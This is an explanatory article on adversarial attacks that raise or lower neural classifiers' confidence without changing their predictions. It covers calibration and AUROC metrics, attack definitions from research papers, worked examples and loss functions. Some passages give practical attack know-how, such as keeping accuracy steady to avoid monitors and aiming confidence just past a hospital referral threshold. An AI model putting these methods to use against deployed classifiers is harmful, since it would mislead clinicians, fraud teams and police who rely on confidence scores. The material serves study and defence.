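# Overconfidence and underconfidence attacks on neural classifiers

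## What does a classifier's confidence mean, and how is it judged?

A neural classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a patient's record, to one of a fixed list of classes. It does this through a long chain of simple calculations, using adjustable numbers called weights that are set by training on examples with known labels. The network also outputs a probability for the class it chooses, called the confidence, and many systems act on that number. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a car that turns to its other sensors when its obstacle detector has low confidence, and a hospital that passes a doubtful automated diagnosis to a doctor. Small changes to an input can raise the confidence (an overconfidence attack) or lower it (an underconfidence attack), often without changing the class. How much harm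 this does depends on how useful the confidence was before the attack, which can be measured in two quite different ways.

### From class scores to probabilities

The last layer of the network produces one number per class, the logit. Logits can be positive or negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: with K classes and logits $z_1, \ldots, z_K$, the probability of class k is

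$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms sum to one.

Suppose a network has three classes and a picture yields logits of 2.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and 0.1 for fox. Softmax converts these into probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, cat, and the confidence is that probability, 0.66. The margin is the confidence minus the probability of the runner-up, dog, so it is 0.66 − 0.24 = 0.42.

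The classifier predicts "cat" as long as the cat logit is the largest of the three, but its confidence depends on how much larger that logit is than the others. Raising the cat logit to 5.0 increases the confidence to 0.97, and lowering it to 1.1 reduces the confidence to 0.44. The prediction is still "cat" in both cases, so accuracy does not change. With K classes, the confidence cannot fall below 1/K (one third here), because the K probabilities sum to one and the confidence is the largest of them.

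Entropy takes in the whole list of probabilities and not only the top one or two:

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when all classes are equally likely. For the cat picture, it is 0.85 out of a maximum of 1.10, using natural logarithms. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) describes entropy as a standard measure of the uncertainty in the task itself, as when a handwritten "5" could just as well be an "S".

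Confidence, margin and entropy usually move together, but not always. For example, the probabilities (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) have the same confidence. The first list has a much smaller margin (0.01 against 0.25), which suggests more doubt, but it also has lower entropy (0.74 against 1.04), which suggests less. An attacker who wants to raise or lower "uncertainty" therefore has to choose a measure of it.

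### Calibration

The softmax guarantees numbers that behave like probabilities on paper. It does not guarantee that a confidence of 0.8 goes with being right 80% of the time. When it does, the classifier is calibrated. Guo and colleagues write perfect calibration as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 predictions at 0.8, then, 80 should be right.

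Calibration is a property of a group of predictions. Lane (2025) points out in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* that a single prediction is either right or wrong, so any confidence between 0 and 1 differs from the outcome. But if seven out of ten predictions made with 0.7 confidence are right, the group is perfectly calibrated.

Since few predictions share exactly the same confidence, the usual procedure sorts them into M bins of equal width and compares, within each bin, the average confidence with the fraction right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

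$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

Here $B_m$ is the m-th bin, $|B_m|$ the number of predictions in it, and n the total. Zero is the best score.

Take 100 predictions which fall into just two groups:

| Confidence | Predictions | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 51 | 0.85 | +0.05 |
| 0.6 | 40 | 28 | 0.70 | −0.10 |

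The classifier is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. Without the absolute value in the formula, the two errors would nearly cancel, giving 0.03 − 0.04 = −0.01. (Lane lists a signed version of the metric that subtracts confidence from accuracy, which would give +0.01.) Anyone who compared only average confidence, 0.78, with average accuracy, 0.79, would think this classifier almost perfectly calibrated.

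Networks that nobody has attacked vary in how well calibrated they are. In 2017, Guo and colleagues compared a 5-layer network of an older design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the deeper one was more accurate but had an average confidence well above its accuracy. This pattern has not held up as a general rule. Lane cites later work in which recent models, especially those that do not use convolutions (filters that slide across the image), are among the best calibrated. In *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023) measured 523 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found almost no overall correlation between ECE and either accuracy or size. Their best calibrated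 model had an ECE of 0.0054. Because it isn't safe to assume that a network starts out overconfident, its ECE under attack should be reported alongside its ECE without the attack.

### What a low ECE can hide

A classifier that made the same 100 predictions as the one in the table, but gave each a confidence of 0.79, would have an ECE of exactly zero because its accuracy is also 0.79. Its confidence scores would be useless for deciding which answers to trust, since right and wrong answers would have the same score. This is the first of Lane's seven objections to the metric.

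Averaging within a bin can also hide errors. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) gives the example of a bin in which half the outputs are 0.35 and half are 0.65, while the true rate is 0.5. The average output is 0.5, so the measured gap is zero, although every output is off by 0.15. Narrower bins would separate the two halves, but each would hold fewer predictions, making its average noisier. This noise pushes ECE upwards, and *V-ECE* (2026) notes that the usual estimate is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) describes binned estimates as biased and highly sensitive to implementation choices, especially the number of bins. Lane reports that the estimate shrinks as the test set grows, even when the model's calibration is fixed. Comparing ECE before and after an attack is therefore fair only if both measurements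 use the same inputs and the same bins.

*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) also stresses that ECE can jump when the outputs hardly change. For example, if half the answers in a dataset are yes, a yes-or-no classifier that gives "yes" a probability of exactly 1/2 on every input has an ECE of zero. Suppose its output then rises slightly wherever the answer is yes and falls slightly wherever the answer is no. Every output just above 1/2 now goes with a yes and every output just below it with a no. Without binning, the gap between the output and the actual frequency of yes is nearly 1/2 throughout, so ECE rises to nearly 1/2 even though the outputs now separate the two answers perfectly.

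Raising a model's confidence can lower its ECE. In the table above, raising the second group's confidence from 0.6 to 0.7 closes the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, and ECE falls from 0.07 to 0.03. An attacker who raises the confidence of an underconfident model may therefore improve its calibration as measured by ECE.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

The other thing to ask of confidence is that right answers should get more of it than wrong ones. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve comes from sliding an acceptance threshold down through the confidences and plotting the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted. The area under it has a simple meaning, which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains as a bet: draw one right and one wrong prediction at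 random, bet that the right one has the higher confidence, and AUROC is how often you win. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives the formula, with ties counted as half a win:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(C^{+} > C^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(C^{+} = C^{-})$$

where $C^{+}$ is the confidence of a random right answer and $C^{-}$ that of a random wrong one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a coin flip 0.5.

The classifier in the table has 79 right answers (51 at 0.9 and 28 at 0.6) and 21 wrong ones (9 at 0.9 and 12 at 0.6), which makes 1,659 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 612 pairs and ties in 795. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (612 + 397.5) / 1,659, or about 0.61, which is weak. The constant 0.79 model ties on every pair and scores 0.5, so its AUROC is worse than this classifier's even though its ECE is better.

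Galil and colleagues give a starker example. Model A predicts whether a share price will rise, fall or stay level. It is right 95% of the time and always outputs a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. Model A has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5, while Model B has an ECE of 0.4 and an AUROC of 1. An investor who may decline to trade can act only on Model B's 0.6 predictions and never lose. A weather forecaster has to give a probability every day, so for that job Galil and colleagues recommend a calibration measure instead.

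An accurate classifier can still be poor at ranking its predictions by how likely they are to be correct. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) tested how well entropy identified each method's mistakes. The most accurate of the four baseline methods had an accuracy of 0.767 but an AUROC of only 0.584 on that test.

AUROC has the opposite weakness, since it depends only on the order of the confidences, not their values. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) gives an example of three predictions with confidences of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, where the first two are right and the third is wrong. AUROC is 1, and it would still be 1 if all three confidences were below 0.01 in the same order. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) constructs two models with identical rankings, one of which has all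 its confidences between 0.9 and 1.0. The two models have the same AUROC but different ECEs. An attack that raised every confidence without changing the order would therefore leave AUROC unchanged.

In real networks, ranking and calibration are only loosely connected, so AUROC and ECE cannot substitute for each other. Across the 523 ImageNet models, Galil and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.44 between AUROC and ECE, so models with better ranking tended to have lower calibration error. Within families of similar design, the relation could reverse. The correlation was −0.74 for 33 ResNets, an established type of convolutional network, but +0.76 for 28 networks of a newer type, XCiT, in which models with better ranking tended to have worse calibration.

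### Small changes to the input

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a barely perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) observed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks often give these wrong answers with high confidence.

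Formally, the attacker replaces an input x by x + δ and must keep δ within a perturbation budget ε:

$$\|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon$$

The bars denote a norm, a way to measure size, and what the budget ε allows depends on which norm is used. Under the $L_\infty$ norm, ε caps the change to any single number in the input. If an image's brightness values run from 0 to 1, an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.005 lets the attacker change every value by up to half a percent of the scale. The $L_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, so ε caps the overall size of the change. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every value by 0.005 has an $L_2$ size of about 1.9, and an attacker with that $L_2$ budget could instead turn one pixel from black to white.

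The ordinary attack aims at a wrong label. The attacker searches within the budget for a δ that makes some other class overtake the right one, either any other class or a particular one chosen in advance. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast method does it in a single step:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \, \text{loss}(f(x), y)\right)$$

The loss measures how badly the network's output f(x) fits the true label y. Its gradient shows whether increasing each pixel value would raise or lower the loss, and the attacker moves every value by the full ε in the direction that raises it.

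To compute that gradient, the attacker needs the network's weights, which is called white-box access. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be the full list of probabilities or just the predicted class. This attacker has to estimate how to change the input from many queries or use gradients from a substitute network. *Calibration Attacks* (Obadinma, Zhu and Guo, 2024) therefore measures a black-box attack's efficiency by the number of queries.

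An attacker may still prefer to change the confidence but not the predicted label, because a drop in accuracy would alert anyone monitoring the model's error rate. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, add that this requires smaller changes to the input than changing the label does, since the input only has to move closer to or further from the boundary between two classes, without crossing it.

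## What is an overconfidence attack, and what is an underconfidence attack?

An overconfidence attack changes an input so that the classifier's output shows more certainty than is justified, and an underconfidence attack changes it so that the output shows less. Researchers agree on this but disagree about which number the attacker has to change and whether the predicted class has to stay the same.

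### Two definitions

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) define a good uncertainty measure as one that is high where mistakes are likely and low where they are unlikely. They use this criterion because an input has a true class but no true uncertainty to compare an estimate with. An attack succeeds by breaking that relationship. Their overconfidence attack searches for the change to the input, within the perturbation budget, that makes the measure as low as possible, and their underconfidence attack searches for the change that makes it as high as possible. The definition doesn't mention the true class, and the predicted class is free to change.

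This definition works with any measure of uncertainty, such as entropy or the variance of predictions across a deep ensemble, and an attacker can target either of these. A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained from different random starting weights. If five networks all give "cat" and "dog" a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy of their average prediction is high but the variance is zero, which suggests that the picture itself is ambiguous. If some of the networks are sure of "cat" and the others are sure of "dog", both measures are high, which suggests that the networks have not learned enough to classify the picture.

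Obadinma and colleagues define both attacks using only the softmax probabilities. Their overconfidence attack raises the probability of the class the model predicted for the original input. Their underconfidence attack reduces the gap between that class's probability and that of the second most probable class. Both attacks must be label-preserving, meaning that the model predicts the same class for the altered input as for the original.

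The two definitions give different results if an attacker changes the probabilities for the earlier picture from 0.66 for cat, 0.24 for dog and 0.10 for fox to 0.32, 0.35 and 0.33. The entropy is then 1.098 out of a maximum of 1.099, so this is a nearly perfect underconfidence attack by the 2023 definition. It fails by the definition of Obadinma and colleagues because the prediction has changed from "cat" to "dog".

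The extra condition rarely matters for overconfidence attacks, because the easiest way to make a classifier appear more certain is to raise the score of the class it already predicts. Ledda and colleagues ran two overconfidence attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and accuracy did not fall, although their definition would have allowed it to.

The requirement to preserve the predicted label can matter a great deal for underconfidence attacks. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the label-preserving definitions to graph neural networks, which classify the members of a network (such as accounts in a payment system) partly by their links to one another. The attacker adds or removes links, and changing a single link can be enough to make the second most likely class the most likely, which changes the label. Many of the paper's underconfidence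 attacks failed without making any change, mostly on predictions with a confidence of around 0.55.

Language models seem to be less sensitive to whether an attack must keep the model's answer. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared attacks with and without this condition, using the confidence that language models state in words. Sometimes one kind of attack lowered confidence more and sometimes the other did, but the difference was always minor.

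### How low does confidence have to go?

Dang and colleagues also object to treating a small margin as the goal of an underconfidence attack. With 100 classes, a prediction that splits its probability evenly between two of them has a margin of zero and a confidence of 0.5. A prediction that gives every class 0.01 also has a margin of zero, but its confidence is only 0.01. They argue that the second case, in which each of the K classes gets 1/K, is the worst case, and that an attacker who minimizes the margin has no reason to prefer it.

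The procedure of Obadinma and colleagues stops once the margin falls below 0.01, which can happen while confidence is still close to a half. How much this matters depends on how the victim system uses the output. A system that refers every prediction with confidence below 0.7 to a person will refer both. A system that uses entropy will compute 0.69 for the first and 4.61 for the second, and may well treat them differently.

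### What the attacker has to know

Neither definition requires the attacker to know the true class. Obadinma and colleagues use only the class the model predicts for the unaltered input, which anyone who can query the model can see. Ledda and colleagues, in their 2024 paper on adversarial training, say this appeals to attackers. Their example is a system that decides whether a patient's data are sufficient for a diagnosis. An attacker without any medical knowledge could raise the uncertainty for every patient and overwhelm the hospital with unnecessary tests.

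Attacks that treat right and wrong answers differently are more demanding because the attacker has to know which answers are right. Galil and El-Yaniv's attack, for example, lowers the classifier's confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones. They acknowledge that this requirement is a weakness for large-scale attacks and suggest two ways around it.

An attacker can use another accurate model's predictions in place of the true labels. This works only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. When both make the same mistake, the attacker treats the victim model's wrong answer as correct and lowers its confidence, which helps the victim.

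An attacker can also choose whether to raise or lower confidence based on the predicted class, ignoring the true one. For example, an attacker who wants to ruin a lending company could raise confidence whenever its model predicts approval and lower it whenever the model predicts refusal. Some of the applicants whose approval now looks certain will default.

An attacker may need knowledge other than the inputs' true classes. Ledda and colleagues point to work by Zeng and colleagues in which the attacker makes inputs unlike anything in the training data look familiar to the model. That attacker has to know which inputs are unfamiliar.

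### Integrity and availability

In computer security, an attack on integrity makes a system accept or produce something it shouldn't, and an attack on availability stops the system from doing its job. Ledda and colleagues use these terms to distinguish the two kinds of attack. An overconfidence attack threatens integrity because it gets bad outputs accepted, while an underconfidence attack threatens availability because it leads people or later stages of the system to discard good outputs.

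Their integrity example is a tool that counts crowds from surveillance video and gives the police an uncertainty interval for each count. In bad light or extreme weather the tool may count too few people, but officers know to disregard the number when the interval is wide. If an attacker narrows the interval, the officers may trust the low count, and people may be hurt. Their availability example is a doctor who uses uncertainty to decide which automated tumour outlines to check closely. If an attacker raises the uncertainty of all the outlines, the doctor has to check every one closely and the tool no longer saves time.

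Dang and colleagues find both kinds of attack in fraud detection. A fraudster who links an account to highly trusted ones may get it classified as legitimate with high confidence, so no one checks it. Linking the account to a mixture of honest and fraudulent ones could instead lower its fraud score from 99% to 60%. The account is still classified as fraudulent, but the score is too low for an automatic response, so a person has to review it. The review takes up bank staff time and gives the fraudster longer to act, so attacks on availability and attacks on integrity aren't sharply distinct.

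The mapping depends on someone accepting outputs with low uncertainty and checking or discarding the rest. If nobody acts on the uncertainty, an attack that changes it without changing the predicted label has no effect.

### Raising confidence and causing overconfidence

Despite its name, an overconfidence attack does not always make its victim overconfident, because the result depends on the model's calibration before the attack. An underconfident model may become better calibrated, as the earlier calibration example showed. But if the model was already well calibrated, the attack makes it overconfident. For example, if 80 out of 100 predictions made at 0.80 are right, raising them all to 0.99 creates a gap of 0.19 between confidence and accuracy.

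Raising the confidence of a wrong answer from 0.80 to 0.99 does the harm that an overconfidence attacker wants, especially if the system acts on any answer above 0.95. The same change to a single right answer brings its confidence closer to the outcome. An underconfidence attack does harm by lowering the confidence of right answers, while lowering the confidence of a wrong answer helps the victim.

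This also happens in experiments. Obadinma and colleagues ran their overconfidence attack on a vision transformer with an accuracy of 0.935 on CIFAR-100. The attack raised average confidence from 0.882 to 0.974, so the model went from underconfident by 0.053 to overconfident by 0.039. ECE fell from 0.064 to 0.043, an apparent improvement, because it ignores the sign of the error and the error had become smaller.

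Ledda and colleagues used a signed version of ECE for this reason. They tested 23 adversarially trained classifiers, meaning models trained on inputs perturbed to raise their loss. Most were underconfident to begin with. After an overconfidence attack, only nine were overconfident on average, and two of those had been slightly overconfident already. One of the others had an average confidence 0.14 below its accuracy before the attack and a signed error of 0.00 after it.

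An overconfidence attack can do damage even when the signed average is zero, because the right answers can offset wrong answers that have become much more confident. To tell whether it did, we have to check the confidence of the wrong answers separately.

### Combining the two directions

An attacker who knows the true classes can choose the attack that worsens calibration on each input. Obadinma and colleagues define a maximum miscalibration attack as one that runs the overconfidence attack on every input the model gets wrong and the underconfidence attack on every input it gets right. The attacker's ideal result is a confidence of 1 for all wrong answers and 1/K for all right ones.

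It is easy to work out how bad this can get. Let q be the model's accuracy. The wrong answers make up a share of 1 − q, and each has a confidence of 1 and an accuracy of 0, so their gap is 1. The right answers make up a share of q, and their gap is 1 − 1/K. Weighting the two gaps by these shares gives

$$\text{ECE}_{\max} = (1 - q) \cdot 1 + q\left(1 - \frac{1}{K}\right) = 1 - \frac{q}{K}$$

which is the upper bound that Obadinma and colleagues prove. A more accurate model has a slightly lower bound, but with many classes the bound is close to 1 for any model.

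*Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026) uses the same idea to train a model that outlines objects in images. During training, an adversary searches for cases where the model is confident but wrong or uncertain but correct, and the model learns from them.

A random confidence attack gives each input a target confidence drawn at random between 1/K and 1. If the target is above the input's current confidence, the attacker runs the overconfidence attack, and if it is below, the underconfidence attack. The attacker doesn't need the true labels. Obadinma and colleagues regard this attack as weaker in theory than maximum miscalibration but harder to predict, since the direction varies from input to input and the resulting confidences often look reasonable. However, these confidences indicate very little about whether an answer is right, because right and wrong answers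 are equally likely to get a low target.

The 100 predictions from the earlier calibration example, 79 of them right, allow a comparison. Suppose that there are ten classes and that the attacker always gets exactly the confidence that the attack aims for. (Real attackers have a limited budget and fall short of this.)

| Attack | Confidence afterwards | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 for 60 predictions, 0.6 for 40 | 0.07 | 0.61 |
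| Overconfidence | 1 for all | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Underconfidence | 0.1 for all | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| Random confidence | anything from 0.1 to 1 | about 0.29 | about 0.5 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 1 if wrong, 0.1 if right | 0.92 | 0 |

Attacks that don't use the true labels can at worst, if they succeed completely, make confidence useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. A maximum miscalibration attack uses the true labels to reverse the ranking, so that every wrong answer has more confidence than every right one.

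Ledda and colleagues argue that every attack on uncertainty reduces to the two basic directions. The attacker has to change the uncertainty of individual inputs, and the attack budget limits how low or high each input's uncertainty can go. An overconfidence attack finds the lowest value and an underconfidence attack finds the highest. A maximum miscalibration attack uses one of these extremes for each input, and a random confidence attack aims for a value between them. A defender who knows both extremes for each input therefore knows the limits of every such attack, including new ones.

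The argument is convincing for images, with some qualifications. It requires that the attacker can reach the values between the two ends. For images this is essentially true, because the network's output changes continuously as the attacker moves gradually from one perturbation to the other. On a graph, the attacker adds or removes whole links, so the confidence may jump past the target. The argument also covers one measure at a time, so limits on entropy don't directly give limits on confidence or margin. An attacker who must preserve the label may also have a narrower range than one who need not.

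### From detector to target

Researchers first studied uncertainty under attack in the hope of detecting ordinary adversarial examples. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, reasoned that such inputs lie away from the data a network has learned from, so the network should be unsure about them. They measured this uncertainty by running each input through the network 50 times with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units, and recording how much the outputs varied. Combined with a measure of distance from the training data, this variation separated adversarial images of handwritten digits from normal and noisy ones with an AUROC of 0.926. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, found further support for the idea but also showed that dropout misses some of the uncertainty it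 should capture.

According to Ledda and colleagues, the dropout detector caught 96% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 with a false-positive rate of 1%, but Carlini and Wagner (2017) then designed an attack that both changed the class and lowered the variance. This attack got past the detector 98% of the time, but it needed notably large perturbations.

In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) searched for the smallest change to an input that would produce a wrong answer with confidence above 0.95 and no more uncertainty than the original. They attacked a Gaussian process classifier, a statistical model that provides its own uncertainty estimates, and found such examples every time, though the confidence often fell just short of the target, at around 0.948. The same inputs also led Bayesian neural networks, which average over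 many possible settings of the weights, to give wrong answers with high confidence and low uncertainty. Grosse and colleagues concluded that these measures "cannot be used as a defense". Their experiments covered only small two-class problems, which is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, but even a single adaptive attack shows that low uncertainty doesn't guarantee a safe input.

In all of this work the attacker still wanted a wrong class, and uncertainty was just an obstacle. It became the target itself around 2021. Ledda and colleagues call Galil and El-Yaniv the first to attack an uncertainty measure, while Dang and colleagues give priority to work on Dirichlet-based models, which output a distribution over possible lists of class probabilities. According to Dang and colleagues, those earlier attacks often reduced accuracy too, whereas Galil and El-Yaniv left every prediction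 as it was. The 2023 and 2024 definitions then separated the two directions and dropped the need for true labels, leaving four main types of attack:

| Attack | Direction | True labels needed? | Typical victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Confidence up, or uncertainty down | No | Police who trust a crowd count made in bad light |
| Underconfidence | Confidence down, or uncertainty up | No | A hospital where doctors check every uncertain result |
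| Maximum miscalibration | Up on wrong answers, down on right ones | Yes | A lender that grants only the loans its model is surest of |
| Random confidence | Up or down, towards a random target | No | A review team that works through cases in order of confidence |

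## How is each attack written as a loss function?

An attacker searches for a perturbation by comparing candidate inputs on a loss, a single number that falls as the attack gets closer to its goal. Below, $k$ is the class the model predicts for the original input, $p_k$ is the probability of that class on the altered input, and $p_r$ is the largest probability of any other class on the altered input. As long as the predicted class stays the same, $p_k$ is the confidence and $p_k - p_r$ is the margin.

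### The two basic losses

Obadinma and colleagues minimise one of these two losses, on condition that the model still predicts k:

$$L_{\text{over}} = 1 - p_k \qquad\qquad L_{\text{under}} = p_k - p_r$$

For the cat picture with probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10, the overconfidence loss starts at 0.34 and reaches zero when cat has all the probability. The underconfidence loss starts at 0.42 and reaches zero when cat ties with another class.

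Neither formula is a hinge loss, which has the form max(0, a) and stays at zero once a is no longer positive. But each one equals its hinge wherever the label is preserved. A probability is never above one, so $1 - p_k$ is never negative and

$$\max(0,\, 1 - p_k) = 1 - p_k$$

for every input. The margin is zero or more exactly when no other class has overtaken k, so for every label-preserving input

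$$\max(0,\, p_k - p_r) = p_k - p_r$$

The two versions of the underconfidence loss differ only after the label has flipped. If the cat picture ends up at 0.32 for cat, 0.35 for dog and 0.33 for fox, the plain loss is −0.03 and the hinge is 0. Without the label condition, an attacker minimising the plain loss would push it past the tie towards −1, which is an ordinary misclassification with high confidence. The hinge removes the incentive to go further but doesn't restore the original label. Obadinma and colleagues avoid the problem by rejecting any change to the input that alters the predicted class.

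### Aiming at a chosen confidence

Often an attacker doesn't need the most extreme confidence. If a hospital refers every prediction below 0.7 to a doctor, lowering the confidence to 0.69 is enough. With t as the target confidence, the hinge forms are

$$\max(0,\, t - p_k) \;\text{ for overconfidence} \qquad \max(0,\, p_k - t) \;\text{ for underconfidence}$$

With t = 1, the overconfidence loss is again $1 - p_k$. With t = 0.69, the underconfidence loss on a prediction at 0.90 starts at 0.21, falls with the confidence, and is zero at 0.69 and below. The gradient is also zero there, so a gradient-based attack stops changing the input once it meets the target, even if it has not used the whole perturbation budget.

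Because the loss is flat once the confidence reaches the target t, it doesn't push the confidence any further. A picture with a confidence of exactly 0.69 may cross back over the threshold when the attacker rounds its pixels to whole brightness levels, so a careful attacker sets t slightly beyond the threshold.

Obadinma and colleagues get a similar effect from a stopping rule. Their procedure ends when the loss is below 0.01, which for the overconfidence attack is equivalent to a target of t = 0.99. Their random confidence attack has an explicit target for each input, and the rule as printed ends the search when the confidence equals that target. A step will usually jump over an exact value, whereas the hinge is zero at the target and beyond it. Adding the two hinges gives $|p_k - t|$, which can be used to land near the target from either side.

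A target on $p_k$ doesn't protect the label. The probabilities (0.30, 0.60, 0.05, 0.05) satisfy an underconfidence target of 0.5 for the first class, but the model now predicts the second class with a confidence of 0.60. The attacker can add a hinge penalty for this:

$$L = \max(0,\, p_k - t) + \lambda \, \max(0,\, p_r - p_k + m)$$

The penalty is zero while k leads by at least a small buffer m, and it grows as the lead falls below m. The weight λ scales the penalty. If an attacker near a tie moves 0.01 of probability from k to the runner-up, the first term falls by 0.01 and the penalty rises by 0.02λ, so the move increases the total loss whenever λ is above one half. Unlike a strict condition, a penalty doesn't guarantee that k stays in the lead, so the attacker should check the label at the end.

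The buffer limits how low the target can usefully be. If class k must lead every other class by m, its probability must be at least $1/K + m(K-1)/K$. With four classes and m = 0.05, this minimum is about 0.29. If the target is lower, the two terms cannot both be zero. In the overconfidence attack, a target above 0.5 makes the penalty redundant, because a class with more than half the probability is always the predicted class.

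### Where the hinge comes from

These forms go back to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner compared seven losses for ordinary attacks, the kind that make a model predict a wrong class c. Two of them are hinges on probabilities and one is a hinge on logits:

$$\max(0,\, 0.5 - p_c) \qquad \max\Big(0,\, \max_{i \neq c} p_i - p_c\Big) \qquad \max\Big(0,\, \max_{i \neq c} z_i - z_c\Big)$$

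They chose the logit version for their attack and added a parameter κ, so that it became

$$\max\Big(\max_{i \neq c} z_i - z_c,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

This loss keeps decreasing after class c has the largest logit and becomes constant only when that logit is κ above every other. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the documentation of a software library for such attacks, writes the hinge as $\max(0, \max_{i \neq c} z_i - z_c + \kappa)$. The two versions differ only by the constant κ, so they have the same gradient. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes κ as a minimum degree of robustness, since with κ = 0 a slight further change to the input may undo the attack.

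Carlini and Wagner's attack adds the hinge to a term for the size of the perturbation. Once the hinge is flat, only the size term is left, and further steps make the perturbation smaller. An attack with a fixed budget has no size term, so it stops at that point.

κ is often called a confidence parameter, but it doesn't fix the confidence. A logit gap of κ means that c has $e^{\kappa}$ times the probability of the runner-up. With ten classes and κ = log 9, or about 2.2, the ratio is 9 to 1. The confidence is then 0.9 if the runner-up has all the remaining probability, but only 0.5 if the other nine classes share it equally.

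The published forms include hinges on logits, hinges on the probability of a wrong class, and the two plain losses of Obadinma and colleagues on the originally predicted class. This section derives target hinges on $p_k$, which none of the confidence-attack papers it discusses contains. The overconfidence hinge, $\max(0, t - p_k)$, is Carlini and Wagner's $\max(0, 0.5 - p_c)$ with k in place of c and t in place of 0.5. The underconfidence hinge, $\max(0, p_k - t)$, reverses the sign of the difference. The label penalty is Carlini and Wagner's hinge on the probability gap with c = k and a buffer added.

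### Gradients of the overconfidence losses

Ledda and colleagues (2024) use cross-entropy, the standard training loss, for the overconfidence attack. With the predicted class as the target, cross-entropy is $-\log p_k$. Like $1 - p_k$, it is zero when $p_k$ is 1, but its gradient has a different size.

To see this, take the softmax $p_k = e^{z_k}/S$, where S is the sum of $e^{z_j}$ over all classes. The quotient rule gives

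$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial z_k} = \frac{e^{z_k}}{S} - \frac{e^{2z_k}}{S^2} = p_k(1-p_k) \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial p_k}{\partial z_j} = -p_k\,p_j \;\text{ for } j \neq k$$

The loss $1 - p_k$ therefore has a gradient of size $p_k(1-p_k)$ in the logit of k. It is largest at $p_k = 0.5$, where it is 0.25, and vanishes at both 0 and 1. Taking the logarithm divides the gradient by $p_k$:

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_k)}{\partial z_k} = -\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{p_k} = -(1-p_k)$$

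This vanishes only at $p_k = 1$. At $p_k = 0.001$, the gradient of cross-entropy is a thousand times larger.

The difference between the two losses has a limited effect on overconfidence attacks. The attacker starts from a class the model already predicts, so $p_k$ is at least 1/K and the cross-entropy gradient is at most K times as large as the other. More importantly, the two gradients point in the same direction, because one is a positive multiple of the other. An attack that uses only the sign of the gradient, like Goodfellow and colleagues' fast method, takes the same step with either loss. A black-box attack that only checks whether the loss has fallen also makes the same choices. The gradient's size matters when an attacker takes steps proportional to the gradient or adds the loss to another term, such as the label penalty.

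Carlini and Wagner had this problem with ordinary attacks, in which the target class starts with almost no probability. For one of their losses, the average gradient was about a millionth at the original image and one half at the nearest adversarial example, so no single weight between the loss and the size term works at both points. In their tests on handwritten digits, the logit hinge always found an adversarial example. In the average case, the hinge $\max(0, 0.5 - p_c)$ succeeded on 55% to 71% of inputs and the hinge on the probability gap on 44% to 74%, depending on how the attack kept pixel values within range.

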